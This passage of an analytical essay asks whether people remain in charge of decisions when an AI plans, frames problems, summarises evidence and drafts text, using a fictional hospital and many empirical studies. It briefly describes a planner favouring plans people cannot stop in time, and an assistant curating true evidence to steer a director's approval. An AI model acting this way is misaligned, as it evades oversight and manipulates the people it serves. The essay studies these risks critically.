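The following year, Karnofsky (2012) made the distinction public in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. In his sense, an *agent* calculates which action would do best on some measure and then takes it. A *tool* does the same calculation but shows the user the result in a form they can understand, including the likely effects and other actions that scored well. He argued that a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, because it isn't trying to bring anything about. By this definition, the hospital's assistant is a tool, and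 only the director acts.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, objected to the step in which the program considers every possible action. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Route-finding programs use shortcuts to explore promising roads first, and some run faster by giving up the guarantee of finding the best route. The route the user sees therefore depends on the shortcut as well as the request. For harder problems, he wrote, the answer reflects both the goal and whatever the algorithm "finds easy to invent".

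In the hospital example, twenty yes-or-no questions produce 1,048,576 plans, and a computer could check them all. With sixty questions, checking a million plans a second would take more than 36,000 years, so the assistant would have to skip almost all of them. Two assistants with the same objective but different search methods could then offer the director different plans. Even if she wrote the objective herself, the search method would still influence which plans she saw.

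An AI also selects when it displays the results. Any plan has far more consequences than a person could read about, so someone who asks about a plan's effects is really asking about the effects they care about. Yudkowsky's example is two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program that doesn't account for the value of music might describe the two plans identically. In notes on a design for a planning AI, a commenter called Eli also worried that if the system's model of what people want lacks something important, a plan with an abhorrent feature could rank highly without anything drawing the user's attention to that feature.

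Karnofsky replied in the comments under Yudkowsky's post that ordinary software had repeatedly dealt with such problems. He said that he couldn't make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations but could follow its reasoning well enough from the map on the screen, and that developers improve such programs by looking at the output and adjusting. He was right about maps, because a driver knows what she wants, which is usually to arrive soon. She can also see the roads the program didn't choose, and she finds out within the hour if the route was bad. The director has none of these advantages.

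Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were arguing about safety, and neither asked whose decision it would be. Karnofsky's distinction between a tool and an agent settles less of that question than it seems to. It separates choosing from executing and puts a human in charge of executing, but most of the choosing still happens inside the calculation, which is the same for both. Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried to describe precisely what is gained when a person approves an AI's suggestion, and had not made much progress.

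The standard a planner uses to rank its plans also matters, and even a natural one, such as whether a plan will succeed, can cause problems. *Tools versus agents* points out that a plan people would abandon halfway ranks low by this standard, so the top plans will tend to be ones that people won't want to stop, at least until it is too late. This happens only if the planner takes into account how people will react. A planner that scored each plan as though people would carry it out in full would not have this tendency, but its predictions would be less accurate because it ignored their reactions.

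### Where the difficulty lies

Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, drew a more general lesson in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalised conversation with Wentworth. Wentworth's character asks what would happen if someone asked an AI that only gives answers for a plan to cure cancer. He argues that most of the astronomically many possible plans don't work, and that most of those that do involve gathering resources and power in ways people would hate. People imagine instead that they would get a hundred plans, perhaps half of them reasonable. The hard part is finding a good plan, and it is equally hard whether the AI then acts on the plan or prints it out.

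Raemon's character suggests that a careful researcher could read the plans and reject the bad ones. But the researcher may not be able to tell which plans are bad, and may have to read a great many before reaching a good one.

A commenter replied that the same argument would apply to beating a grandmaster at chess, where it is plainly false, since chess programs find excellent moves without seeking power. This is a good objection to the claim that hard plans are usually dangerous, though the conversation gives no way to tell which tasks are like chess. It doesn't affect the claim about where the work gets done, which chess players seem to accept. If a player secretly consults a program during a tournament, receives four strong moves and picks one, the organisers will disqualify him, even if he points out that he made the final selection.

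If finding the plan is most of the work, one way for a person to take a larger part in it is to read more plans. Each time she doubles the number she considers, she supplies one more of the 20 bits and the assistant supplies one fewer. To supply half of them, she would have to compare 1,024 plans, which at ten minutes each would take more than four weeks of full-time work.

Or she can give instructions before the search begins. In the twenty-question hospital, each question she settles in advance halves the number of plans left, which contributes one bit. An instruction such as "Keep the rehabilitation ward open" takes a few seconds to type. If she settled ten questions this way, 1,024 plans would remain. The assistant would cut these to four and she would pick one, so she would contribute 12 bits and the assistant 8. She would also have to know, before seeing any plans, which ten questions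 to settle and how.

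## What if the AI also says what the problem is?

The director can settle questions in advance only if she knows what she is asking for. At the hospital, the assistant supplied that too, when it turned the £4 million gap into a twelve-month savings exercise. This step, which researchers call problem formulation, turns a loose situation into a defined problem with an objective and a measure of success. It comes before the options and largely determines which of them will look good.

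### Three versions of one task

Suppose the assistant has the same four plans but could aim for the lowest spending, the least harm per pound saved, or the fewest closures. Harm means the number of patients whose treatment is delayed by more than a month. The figures are fictional.

| Plan | Saving | Patients delayed per £1 million saved | Units closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the ward | £5.0 million | 400 | 2 |
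| Contract out the laboratory | £4.5 million | 300 | 1 |
| Merge the clinics | £4.2 million | 200 | 3 |
| Freeze recruitment | £4.0 million | 500 | 0 |

The ranking of the options depends on the aim, even when every figure is accurate. If the aim is low spending, closing the ward, which the assistant recommended, ranks first. If the aim is the least harm per pound, the clinic merger ranks first. If the aim is the fewest closures, the recruitment freeze ranks first and the merger ranks last.

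Contracting out the laboratory ranks second for each of the three aims. A director who cared about all three might well choose it, but an assistant working towards only one of them would never recommend it.

The objective also affects which plans reach the list. Asking the funder for a second year saves nothing and closes nothing, so it ranks last if the aim is low spending but ties for first if the aim is few closures. Harm per pound saved can't be calculated for this plan, because that would mean dividing by zero, so software that scores plans automatically might well discard the plan as an error.

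### How a goal turns into a measure

People formulated problems, badly and well, long before language models could do it for them. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe a case from 2017, when one of them worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American company. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor or thin credit records, and sold those details to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

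Nobody was sure what quality meant. Some staff thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They first agreed that a good lead was one that brought the dealer business, and then that it was someone the dealer could finance. Since dealers had different rules for approving loans, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them.

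But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The team turned to credit scores, which CarCorp had for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that differed between suppliers. Business analysts pointed out that, according to market research and word of mouth, a score over 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. So the task became sorting people into those above and below 500. The models did little better than chance on people near 500, and the company eventually halted the project.

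Each step was a sensible response to a practical obstacle, but together they changed who could benefit. Matching gave almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but under the 500 version, people below the line might never reach one, even if dealers had lent to people like them before. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer, since it would also have reproduced whatever prejudices the dealers already had. They report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of either version. The available data and the cost of getting more had a much larger influence.

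They chose this project because the work of formulating the problem was especially visible in it. They saw similar dynamics in other projects at the company, but a study of one team can't show how often a goal drifts this far.

American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm with records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost the following year, without using race as an input, and the health system treated that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

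The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting care. At the score where the programme automatically selected patients, Black patients therefore had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a correction, replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until patients near the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

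A different objective alone would have made a smaller change. When the researchers trained new models on their own data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted cost and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic illness. Both models predicted cost and illness reasonably well, so checking their accuracy would have given little reason to prefer one to the other. Choosing cost also made some sense, since one purpose of the programme was to save money.

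Doctors made some of the enrolment decisions. The algorithm prompted them to consider the programme for patients above the 55th percentile of risk, and they could use what they knew about the patient. Of those who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic illnesses would have given 29.2%. The doctors used their right to decide, but they corrected only a small part of the disparity that resulted from the choice of objective.

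### Changing only the words

In both of those cases a new measure changed what the system was looking for. A new description can also change people's choices, even when the options stay the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave students a problem about a disease that experts expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% chose the first programme.

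Another group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. This time only 22% chose the certain outcome, although saving 200 out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die. People tended to avoid risk when the options looked like gains and to take risks when they looked like losses.

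In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein et al. retested 13 effects, including this kind of framing, on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, including this one. One could still object that the two descriptions are not quite equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, but an assistant's briefing will also leave things out.

Suppose the merger would certainly keep nine of the hospital's twelve clinics, while a bid for outside money might keep all twelve or only six. The director is more likely to choose the merger if the briefing describes the clinics that stay open, and more likely to risk the bid if it describes the clinics that close. Both descriptions can be accurate, and the assistant has to word the briefing somehow.

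Whoever formulates a problem also decides how much of it to present at once. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people, 73%, took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether you win or lose. When another 86 people saw the pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one. An assistant that split the budget into a staffing decision and a buildings decision could lead the director into the same mistake, even if she judged each one sensibly.

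### A score that changes the weights

A decision aid can affect what people are trying to achieve even when it supplies far less than a full briefing. A judge deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial has to weigh the risk of a new arrest or a missed court date against the defendant's liberty. Supporters of risk scores assume that a score improves the judge's estimate of the risk without changing how the judge weighs it against liberty. Green and Chen (2020) tested this assumption in an online experiment with 2,140 members of the American public, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans.

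People who make different decisions after seeing a score may have changed their estimate of the risk or started to care more about it. Green and Chen separated the two by dividing participants again. Half saw the score, which was a percentage with no advice on what to do, and half did not. Within each half, a quarter estimated the risk for each case, and the rest decided whether to detain the defendant or reject the loan. Green and Chen then used the average estimate for a case as a measure of what the deciders believed about its risk.

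In the bail cases, each extra ten percentage points of risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. People who saw the score became more lenient with defendants they considered low-risk and harsher with those they considered high-risk. In the loan cases, they became more cautious with all applicants. An applicant with an estimated 30% risk of default had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8% chance with it.

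Green and Chen then used models fitted to these answers to simulate what would have happened if the score had improved people's estimates without changing how they weighed risk. The loan scores made people think applicants were much safer, which alone would have cut rejections from 22.2% to 14.9%. With the change in how people weighed risk included, the rate was 23.2%. In the bail cases, that change lowered detention for both Black and White defendants but widened the gap between their detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

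Participants who had seen a score gave risk more weight than those who hadn't, but they didn't seem to notice. They expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than the participants who hadn't seen one.

One weakness of the design is that the people who made the decisions never stated their own estimates. The estimators could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they may have followed the score more closely than the deciders did. If so, the deciders still thought the loan applicants fairly risky, and part of their apparent extra caution came from paying less attention to the score. Asking everybody for both an estimate and a decision would have avoided this, but Green and Chen feared that asking for an estimate would itself make people think about risk.

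Professionals may also behave differently from the public. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive sanctions. A judge who does this may be using the score for her own purposes, which is nearly the opposite of the score changing her priorities without her noticing.

The hospital assistant went well beyond a score, giving the director forecasts, a recommendation and the objective behind both. In a Minneapolis Fed article, the researcher Albright distinguishes a prediction from a recommendation, which adds what somebody should do given the forecast. None of the experiments described here had a language model write the objective, so they don't show how often people would replace an objective written by one.

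### Inherited problems

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that the usual worry about human oversight comes too late. An institution's software turns need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and opportunity into an eligibility threshold. By the time anybody chooses, these categories have settled which futures look realistic or responsible, so the set of options is "not a neutral menu awaiting choice". Ji takes the word *opting* from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for major life-changing decisions that are often hard to reverse. The illusion is that people go through the steps of such a decision while losing the ability to question or revise what it is about. Adding options doesn't help, because a person can have many and still take the decision's aim as given.

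An obvious reply is that people have always worked on problems that others defined. Parents tell children what a good career is, and boards tell directors to balance the budget. CarCorp's staff arrived at the 500 line without a language model, and predicting cost was standard practice across American healthcare. If using someone else's definition of a problem stopped a person from deciding, hardly anybody would ever have decided anything.

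Ji accepts that outside influence on people's aims is unavoidable, but argues that AI compresses it into less time. Advice from teachers, relatives and institutions comes slowly, so people have time to revise what they make of it. An AI system can turn a vague wish into a confident plan before the person has worked out what the plan would require or rule out. This is plausible, but the argument is philosophical, and Ji doesn't measure whether people revise their aims less after talking to an AI than after talking to an adviser. AI's speed could also help people reconsider their aims. The assistant could have written three versions of the hospital's problem within a minute, which few finance teams would have offered to do.

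The reply refutes the claim that a borrowed problem always takes away a person's authorship, but it doesn't show that all borrowed problems are alike. CarCorp's staff argued about what quality meant, and somebody who disliked the 500 line could have reminded the others of the original aim. The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study received a ranking with the objective already built in, and they could object to a patient's place on the list far more easily than to the idea of ranking patients by cost. The director's position is closer to the doctors'. She rejected the assistant's first choice, but only within a twelve-month savings exercise that she had never compared with anything else.

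Unlike the doctors, she could have changed the objective by typing a sentence, such as "patients should not wait longer than they do now". She would then have to check how the assistant measured waiting. If it counted only patients already on a waiting list, it could meet her objective by making the list harder to join.

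## Can a summary decide a question before the reader does?

Even if the director had written the objective herself, and written it well, she would still have learned how her hospital was doing from a few pages that the assistant condensed from 300 documents. Choosing, ordering and condensing the evidence that a decision-maker sees is called curation. An economic model shows that a careful reader of curated evidence can end up making the decision somebody else wanted, even if every statement she reads is true.

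### The prosecutor's test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a hypothetical prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to be right and thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants convictions, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can't lie and must by law report everything his investigation finds, but he decides what to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order.

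Take 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent. With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody, because each defendant is probably innocent. If the prosecutor orders a perfect test, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. He does better with a blunter test that is positive for all 30 guilty defendants and for three in seven of the innocent ones, which is another 30 people. When the judge sees a positive result, the probability of guilt is

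0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5.

That is just enough, so she convicts all 60. The other 40 are certainly innocent, and she acquits them.

| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect test | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best test | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The judge knows how the test works and that the prosecutor chose it to win. She reasons correctly, and ignoring a positive result wouldn't help, since she would be wrong about half of those defendants either way. But she gets 70 verdicts right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

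The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions out of 100, because a rational judge's beliefs have to average out to the 30% probability of guilt she started with. They do if she gives 40 defendants a 0% chance of being guilty and the other 60 a 50% chance. A 61st conviction would pull the probability of guilt among those convicted below the 50% she requires. If she required 90%, he could get at most 33 convictions.

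The laboratory plan could work the same way. Suppose the director thinks there is a 30% chance that an outside contractor would return test results fast enough, and she will sign if that chance reaches 50%. The documents contain enough to settle the question, but the assistant, which is pursuing the saving, reports only whether the contractor beats the national average. Every contractor that is fast enough beats it, and so do three in seven of those that are too slow. A true report that the contractor beats the average therefore raises her estimate to 50%, which justifies signing. Over many such decisions, she would sign six times out of ten, and half of the contractors she signed would be too slow.

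Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a bare recommendation that the reader would always be right to follow can do as much for the sender as any more detailed report. If the director had already given the contractor a 60% chance, the assistant would do best to tell her nothing relevant to the question.

The assistant may not be trying to get anything approved, so the model shows how much selection could achieve, not how much it will. Unlike the judge, the director probably doesn't know the rule by which the assistant decides what to report, which could make things worse for her. If she mistook the national average for a demanding test, the assistant could get her to sign more than six times out of ten. The 60% limit protects only readers who correctly allow for how the sender produced the report.

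The sender also doesn't need to be bound to report everything. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) considers a sender who privately runs as many experiments as he likes and reveals only the results he chooses. The reader doesn't know how many he ran, but she expects him to be selective. Under one condition, he can still do as well as a sender who committed in advance.

### What a slanted summary does to readers

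Two experiments measured how much summaries influence readers. For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues in April 2025 showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed twelve results in random order, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. A language model had written it from the same results, with instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

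The summaries therefore added nothing to what was already on the page, but they moved attitudes towards their side by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. This is a small effect, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of the harms also made people less willing to use the product and changed their views on policy, by slightly smaller amounts. Summaries of the benefits had no statistically clear effect on either. Placing the summary at the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on the other two measures. Summaries of the benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic. That may describe the director's knowledge of the laboratory, though not of the ward.

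Most people finished the experiment in less than five minutes, and they couldn't click on the results or search for anything themselves. Xu and colleagues also had the summaries slanted on purpose, so the study shows how a one-sided summary can affect readers, not how often summaries are one-sided.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews. They asked 278 people to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and bin bags for a friend. For each product, participants read the seller's description. Half then saw the AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and half saw the reviews first. Participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers rewrote real summaries by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each, then paired these with positive or negative reviews, so the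 two sources sometimes disagreed.

On average, the summary moved people's opinion of the product 0.64 points toward the summary's view. By the study's estimates, a summary moved opinions by about 0.9 points when people read it before the reviews and by about 0.4 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same effect whether people read them first or second. When the two sources conflicted, people moved more towards the reviews. So a summary could set a first impression that the reviews could undo, but only for people who went on to read them.

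Participants also ranked how helpful each source had been. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had changed their rating more. The reverse happened in only about 5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much the summaries influence them. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and someone can be swayed by one source and still reasonably find another more helpful. The hand-made summaries were also more one-sided than real ones tend to be, and participants did not spend any money.

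The director read the assistant's briefing first, and perhaps read nothing else. A summary has the most influence when it is read first, and if the director read only the briefing, no later reading could correct it.

### From 300 documents to a few pages

Summaries can mislead in several ways, and some are much easier to catch than others.

One way a summary can decide a question is by changing the tone of its source. For example, a manager's report describes last winter's waiting times as "difficult in places", and the briefing says that they deteriorated badly. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often the tone changes. They had language models summarise product reviews and news interviews, and had another model label each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 26.42%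 of cases.

Only a small share of the changes in framing are outright reversals. The first version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025) breaks the changes down by direction for four models. Most were between neutral and either positive or negative, and at most about 4% of any model's summaries went from positive to negative or the reverse. A changed label isn't always a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a customer praises a tablet at first, then lists its faults and finally says that he is returning it. The classifier labeled the review neutral and the summary negative, but the summary seems fair if it says that he is returning the tablet.

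According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. But the researchers had picked examples in which the summary drastically changed the tone, so the 32-point gap doesn't show the effect of a typical summary.

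The models they tested were mostly small, and the best known, GPT-3.5-turbo, is several generations old. Newer models may do better, but the newer evidence is about rewriting, a related task. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models significantly changed an essay's meaning even when asked only to correct its grammar. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tested three models, including GPT-5.4, on 300 personal stories. When asked simply to improve the stories, all three made them less centred on the first person. A nurse's "I was frightened on nights" might reach the director as "staff raised concerns about night cover", which is accurate but easier to ignore.

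A summary's slant can also come from the documents it summarizes. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from four families judged a news story's severity differently depending on the wording of its headline. If two wards have the same problems, an AI summary may describe one as worse because its manager titled her report "Ward in crisis".

A summary can also turn a limited finding into a general one. Suppose a pilot at one clinic found that evening appointments may have reduced missed visits among patients with diabetes. If the summary reads "evening appointments reduce missed visits," it leaves out that the finding was uncertain and came from patients with diabetes at one clinic. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) uses the term "certainty distortion" for the loss of doubt when models rewrite text.

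A subtler problem is that a summary can favor what came early in the document. The minutes of a board meeting might begin with the finance chief's case for merging the clinics and end nine pages later with a doctor's warning about patients who can't drive, and the AI's briefing might give the case a paragraph and the warning half a line. Alessa and colleagues compared each summary with the beginning, middle and end of the original, and counted it as biased when it was clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. This happened in 10.12% of cases. Position can then matter twice, because the reader may also give more weight to what comes early in the summary.

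Telling a model to be fair does not reliably make its summaries fair. In the first version of the study, Alessa and colleagues instructed one model to be an unbiased summariser, leave nothing out and keep the tone. On product reviews, the share of summaries that changed the tone rose from 14.5% to 15.2%, and the share that leaned towards the beginning of the source text rose from 7.0% to 22.9%.

Finally, the briefing can leave something out. One of the 300 documents is a letter from the ambulance service, in which it warns that the road between the two clinic sites floods most winters. The briefing presents the merger without mentioning the flooding.

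The other faults all leave something on the page that the director can question. She can ask who said that waiting times had deteriorated badly, or where the evidence on evening appointments came from, and compare the answer with the original. But if the ambulance service had never written, a briefing based on the other 299 documents could have been identical, so she cannot tell from reading it, however carefully, whether a letter was left out.

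As with the plans she never saw, she could notice the gap only by knowing something from outside the briefing. She might know the road, or she might know that every site files a yearly safety report and ask why the briefing doesn't mention one. Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that the warning signs are otherwise weak, so a briefing that contains no disagreement will probably feel complete. The researchers judged from people's comments that 89.3% thought they had enough information to decide when the summary and the reviews agreed, and 80.6% when the two conflicted.

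### Nobody can read 300 documents

Even without AI, the director was never going to read all 300 documents, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. Her finance team would have left things out too, perhaps including the letter. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor is human, and their argument does not depend on who does the selecting. The 26.42% figure compares AI summaries with the original texts, not with human summaries, so it does not show that AI summaries are worse than human ones.

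This reply is right about summaries in general. A director who refused to use them would know less about her hospital and probably decide worse. Selected evidence, like a problem taken from someone else, doesn't by itself take away her authorship of the decision.

But human briefings offer some protection. The finance team, the head nurse and the ambulance service can each reach her separately, and they are unlikely to leave out the same things. If one assistant reads everything and writes the only account, a single omission is enough to keep something from her. Asking a second assistant may help less than asking a second colleague, if models lean the same way. *Voice Under Revision* measured 13 features of style, and the three models moved the stories in the same direction on all of them.

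People who select evidence professionally also work under rules. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling any patients, which makes it harder to run a study and quietly change its design. Both rules could be adapted for a briefing, but the first has limits. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example already reports everything he finds and still gets his 60 convictions, because he decides what to look for. They note that an unexpected witness would upset his plan, since he would have to disclose what the witness said even if it hurt his case.

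### A briefing the director can argue with

A briefing is contestable if the director can find out where it might be wrong without redoing all the work. Wang and colleagues suggest features for review summaries that would also suit hospital briefings. Each claim could link to the text that supports it, and the people whose words were summarized could flag claims that misrepresent them. The software could also warn the reader when the summary's tone differs from that of its sources. These features would catch the exaggerated waiting times and the overconfident claim about evening appointments.

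Links to sources would do little about the flooded road, because they can only be attached to claims the briefing makes. To catch an omission, the director needs a list of the documents that doesn't come from the assistant, such as an index from the hospital's own filing system. The assistant could then mark which ones the briefing used and briefly explain why it left out the rest. A list of three hundred documents would take up about ten pages, and "Ambulance service, letter on road access: not used" would stand out to somebody about to merge two clinics. Before the assistant starts, she could also write down the questions the briefing has to answer for every plan, as medical journals ask researchers to do for their studies. The question "How will patients get there in winter?" would have been enough to bring up the flooded road.

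She can also pick ten documents at random and read them in full, which takes less than two hours. If 30 of the 300 mention a problem that the briefing leaves out, there is about a 66% chance that at least one of them will be in her ten. If only the ambulance service mentions it, the chance is about 3%. Random reading can therefore help expose a briefing that plays down a common complaint, but it would usually miss a single important letter, so she would need the index as well.

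The experiment on Amazon's summaries suggests that she should read her ten before opening the briefing. She would then form her first impression of the hospital without the assistant's influence, and the briefing would have to change it.

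## Does reviewing and approving the AI's work put the person back in charge?

The director still has to explain the merger to her board, so she asks the assistant to write the paper. It writes two pages in her name, arguing that merging the clinics is clearly right. She reads them, changes "commence" to "begin" and sends the paper to the board.

Most people would say that a paper drafted by AI belongs to the person who reviewed and signed it. They could have rewritten any sentence or rejected the whole paper, and they knew what it said when they signed it. Voters likewise hold politicians to speeches that somebody else drafted. On this view, a person who can edit or refuse a draft is the author of whatever they approve, no matter who wrote the first version.

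Romer and Rosenthal's model lends some support to the view that reviewing the AI's work puts the person back in charge. Their setter lost all his power once the voter could write in a number of her own, and a person editing the AI's draft can write in any sentence she likes. She is also better placed than somebody choosing among plans, because she doesn't need the assistant to tell her what she thinks. But the argument works only if she actually edits, and if reading the draft doesn't change the opinion she is checking it against.

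### How much do people change?

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 British adults write about politics with and without AI. In the main experiment, 1,501 writers each received three propositions, for example that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A chatbot then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's full text, and the researchers asked the writers to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

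Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. When asked which version they would use to explain their opinion to someone, they chose the AI's in 63% of cases and their own in 16%. They had already written their own, so they weren't simply saving effort. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better.

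Across the project, 11,091 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme than their own paragraphs did, and the text seemed 23.4 points more informative. These figures exclude cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph. The differences were smaller when the AI had the writer's full paragraph to work from, but they remained.

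The researchers also asked the writers how acceptable they would find various kinds of distortion. The writers rated seeming clearer at 80.8 out of 100 and seeming more politically extreme at 35. On average, they were approving text that made them seem more extreme, even though they objected to that change.

In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some had to acknowledge a pop-up warning, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they preferred. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of these distortions is unlikely to explain the writers' choices. That seems too quick. A writer can know about the general tendency without knowing whether a particular paragraph sounds more extreme than she does, and it is hard to read one's own opinion as a stranger would.

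Röttger and colleagues also tried to reduce the AI's shift towards extremity. Telling it to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference, but having it write several paragraphs and using a trained model to pick the one closest to the writer's stance cut the shift by 54.6%. Writers then preferred the AI's paragraph only 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without the fix, probably because the fix also made them sound less clear and less confident. If approval measured how well a text matched its author, writers should have preferred the more faithful version more often.

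A defender of the common view can reply that the writer's own paragraph is the wrong basis for comparison. Somebody who holds a view firmly may write about it hesitantly, and a good ghostwriter would make that firmness clear. The study can't rule this out, though the reply is less convincing for extremity, which most writers said they did not want. The writers also had little at stake, and a director whose job depends on the paper would probably read it more carefully. Even so, her approval would show mainly that she found the paper acceptable, not that she would have argued for the merger as strongly as the assistant did.

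The difference can affect how much readers trust the writer. In another experiment, 802 readers each decided how much of 20p to send to a paragraph's author, knowing that the sum would triple and that the author might return some of it. On average, they sent 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted, and 2.49p more when the AI had greatly changed the impression it gave of the writer. The board may trust the merger paper partly because it conveys a confidence that the director doesn't have.

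### Does the editor's own opinion stay put?

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set up to argue for one side. The suggestions affected the opinions people expressed in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and in a survey afterwards. The paper calls this *latent persuasion*. The software makes some views easier to express than others, without anyone composing a message for a particular audience.

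*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments by several of the same researchers, with 2,582 people in all. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some saw suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Afterwards their opinions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone, as Dolan reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and this had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't account for all of the influence.

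The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its side, while those who wrote alone did not change their opinions. Most people disagreed that the assistant had influenced them, and roughly three-quarters called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling them about it immediately afterwards.

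In the first experiment, roughly 30% of people accepted none of the suggested text, yet their opinions still ended up closer to the AI's. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the common view that reviewing and approving the AI's work puts the person back in charge. It is more striking because one would expect people who reject every suggestion to disagree with the suggestions more than most.

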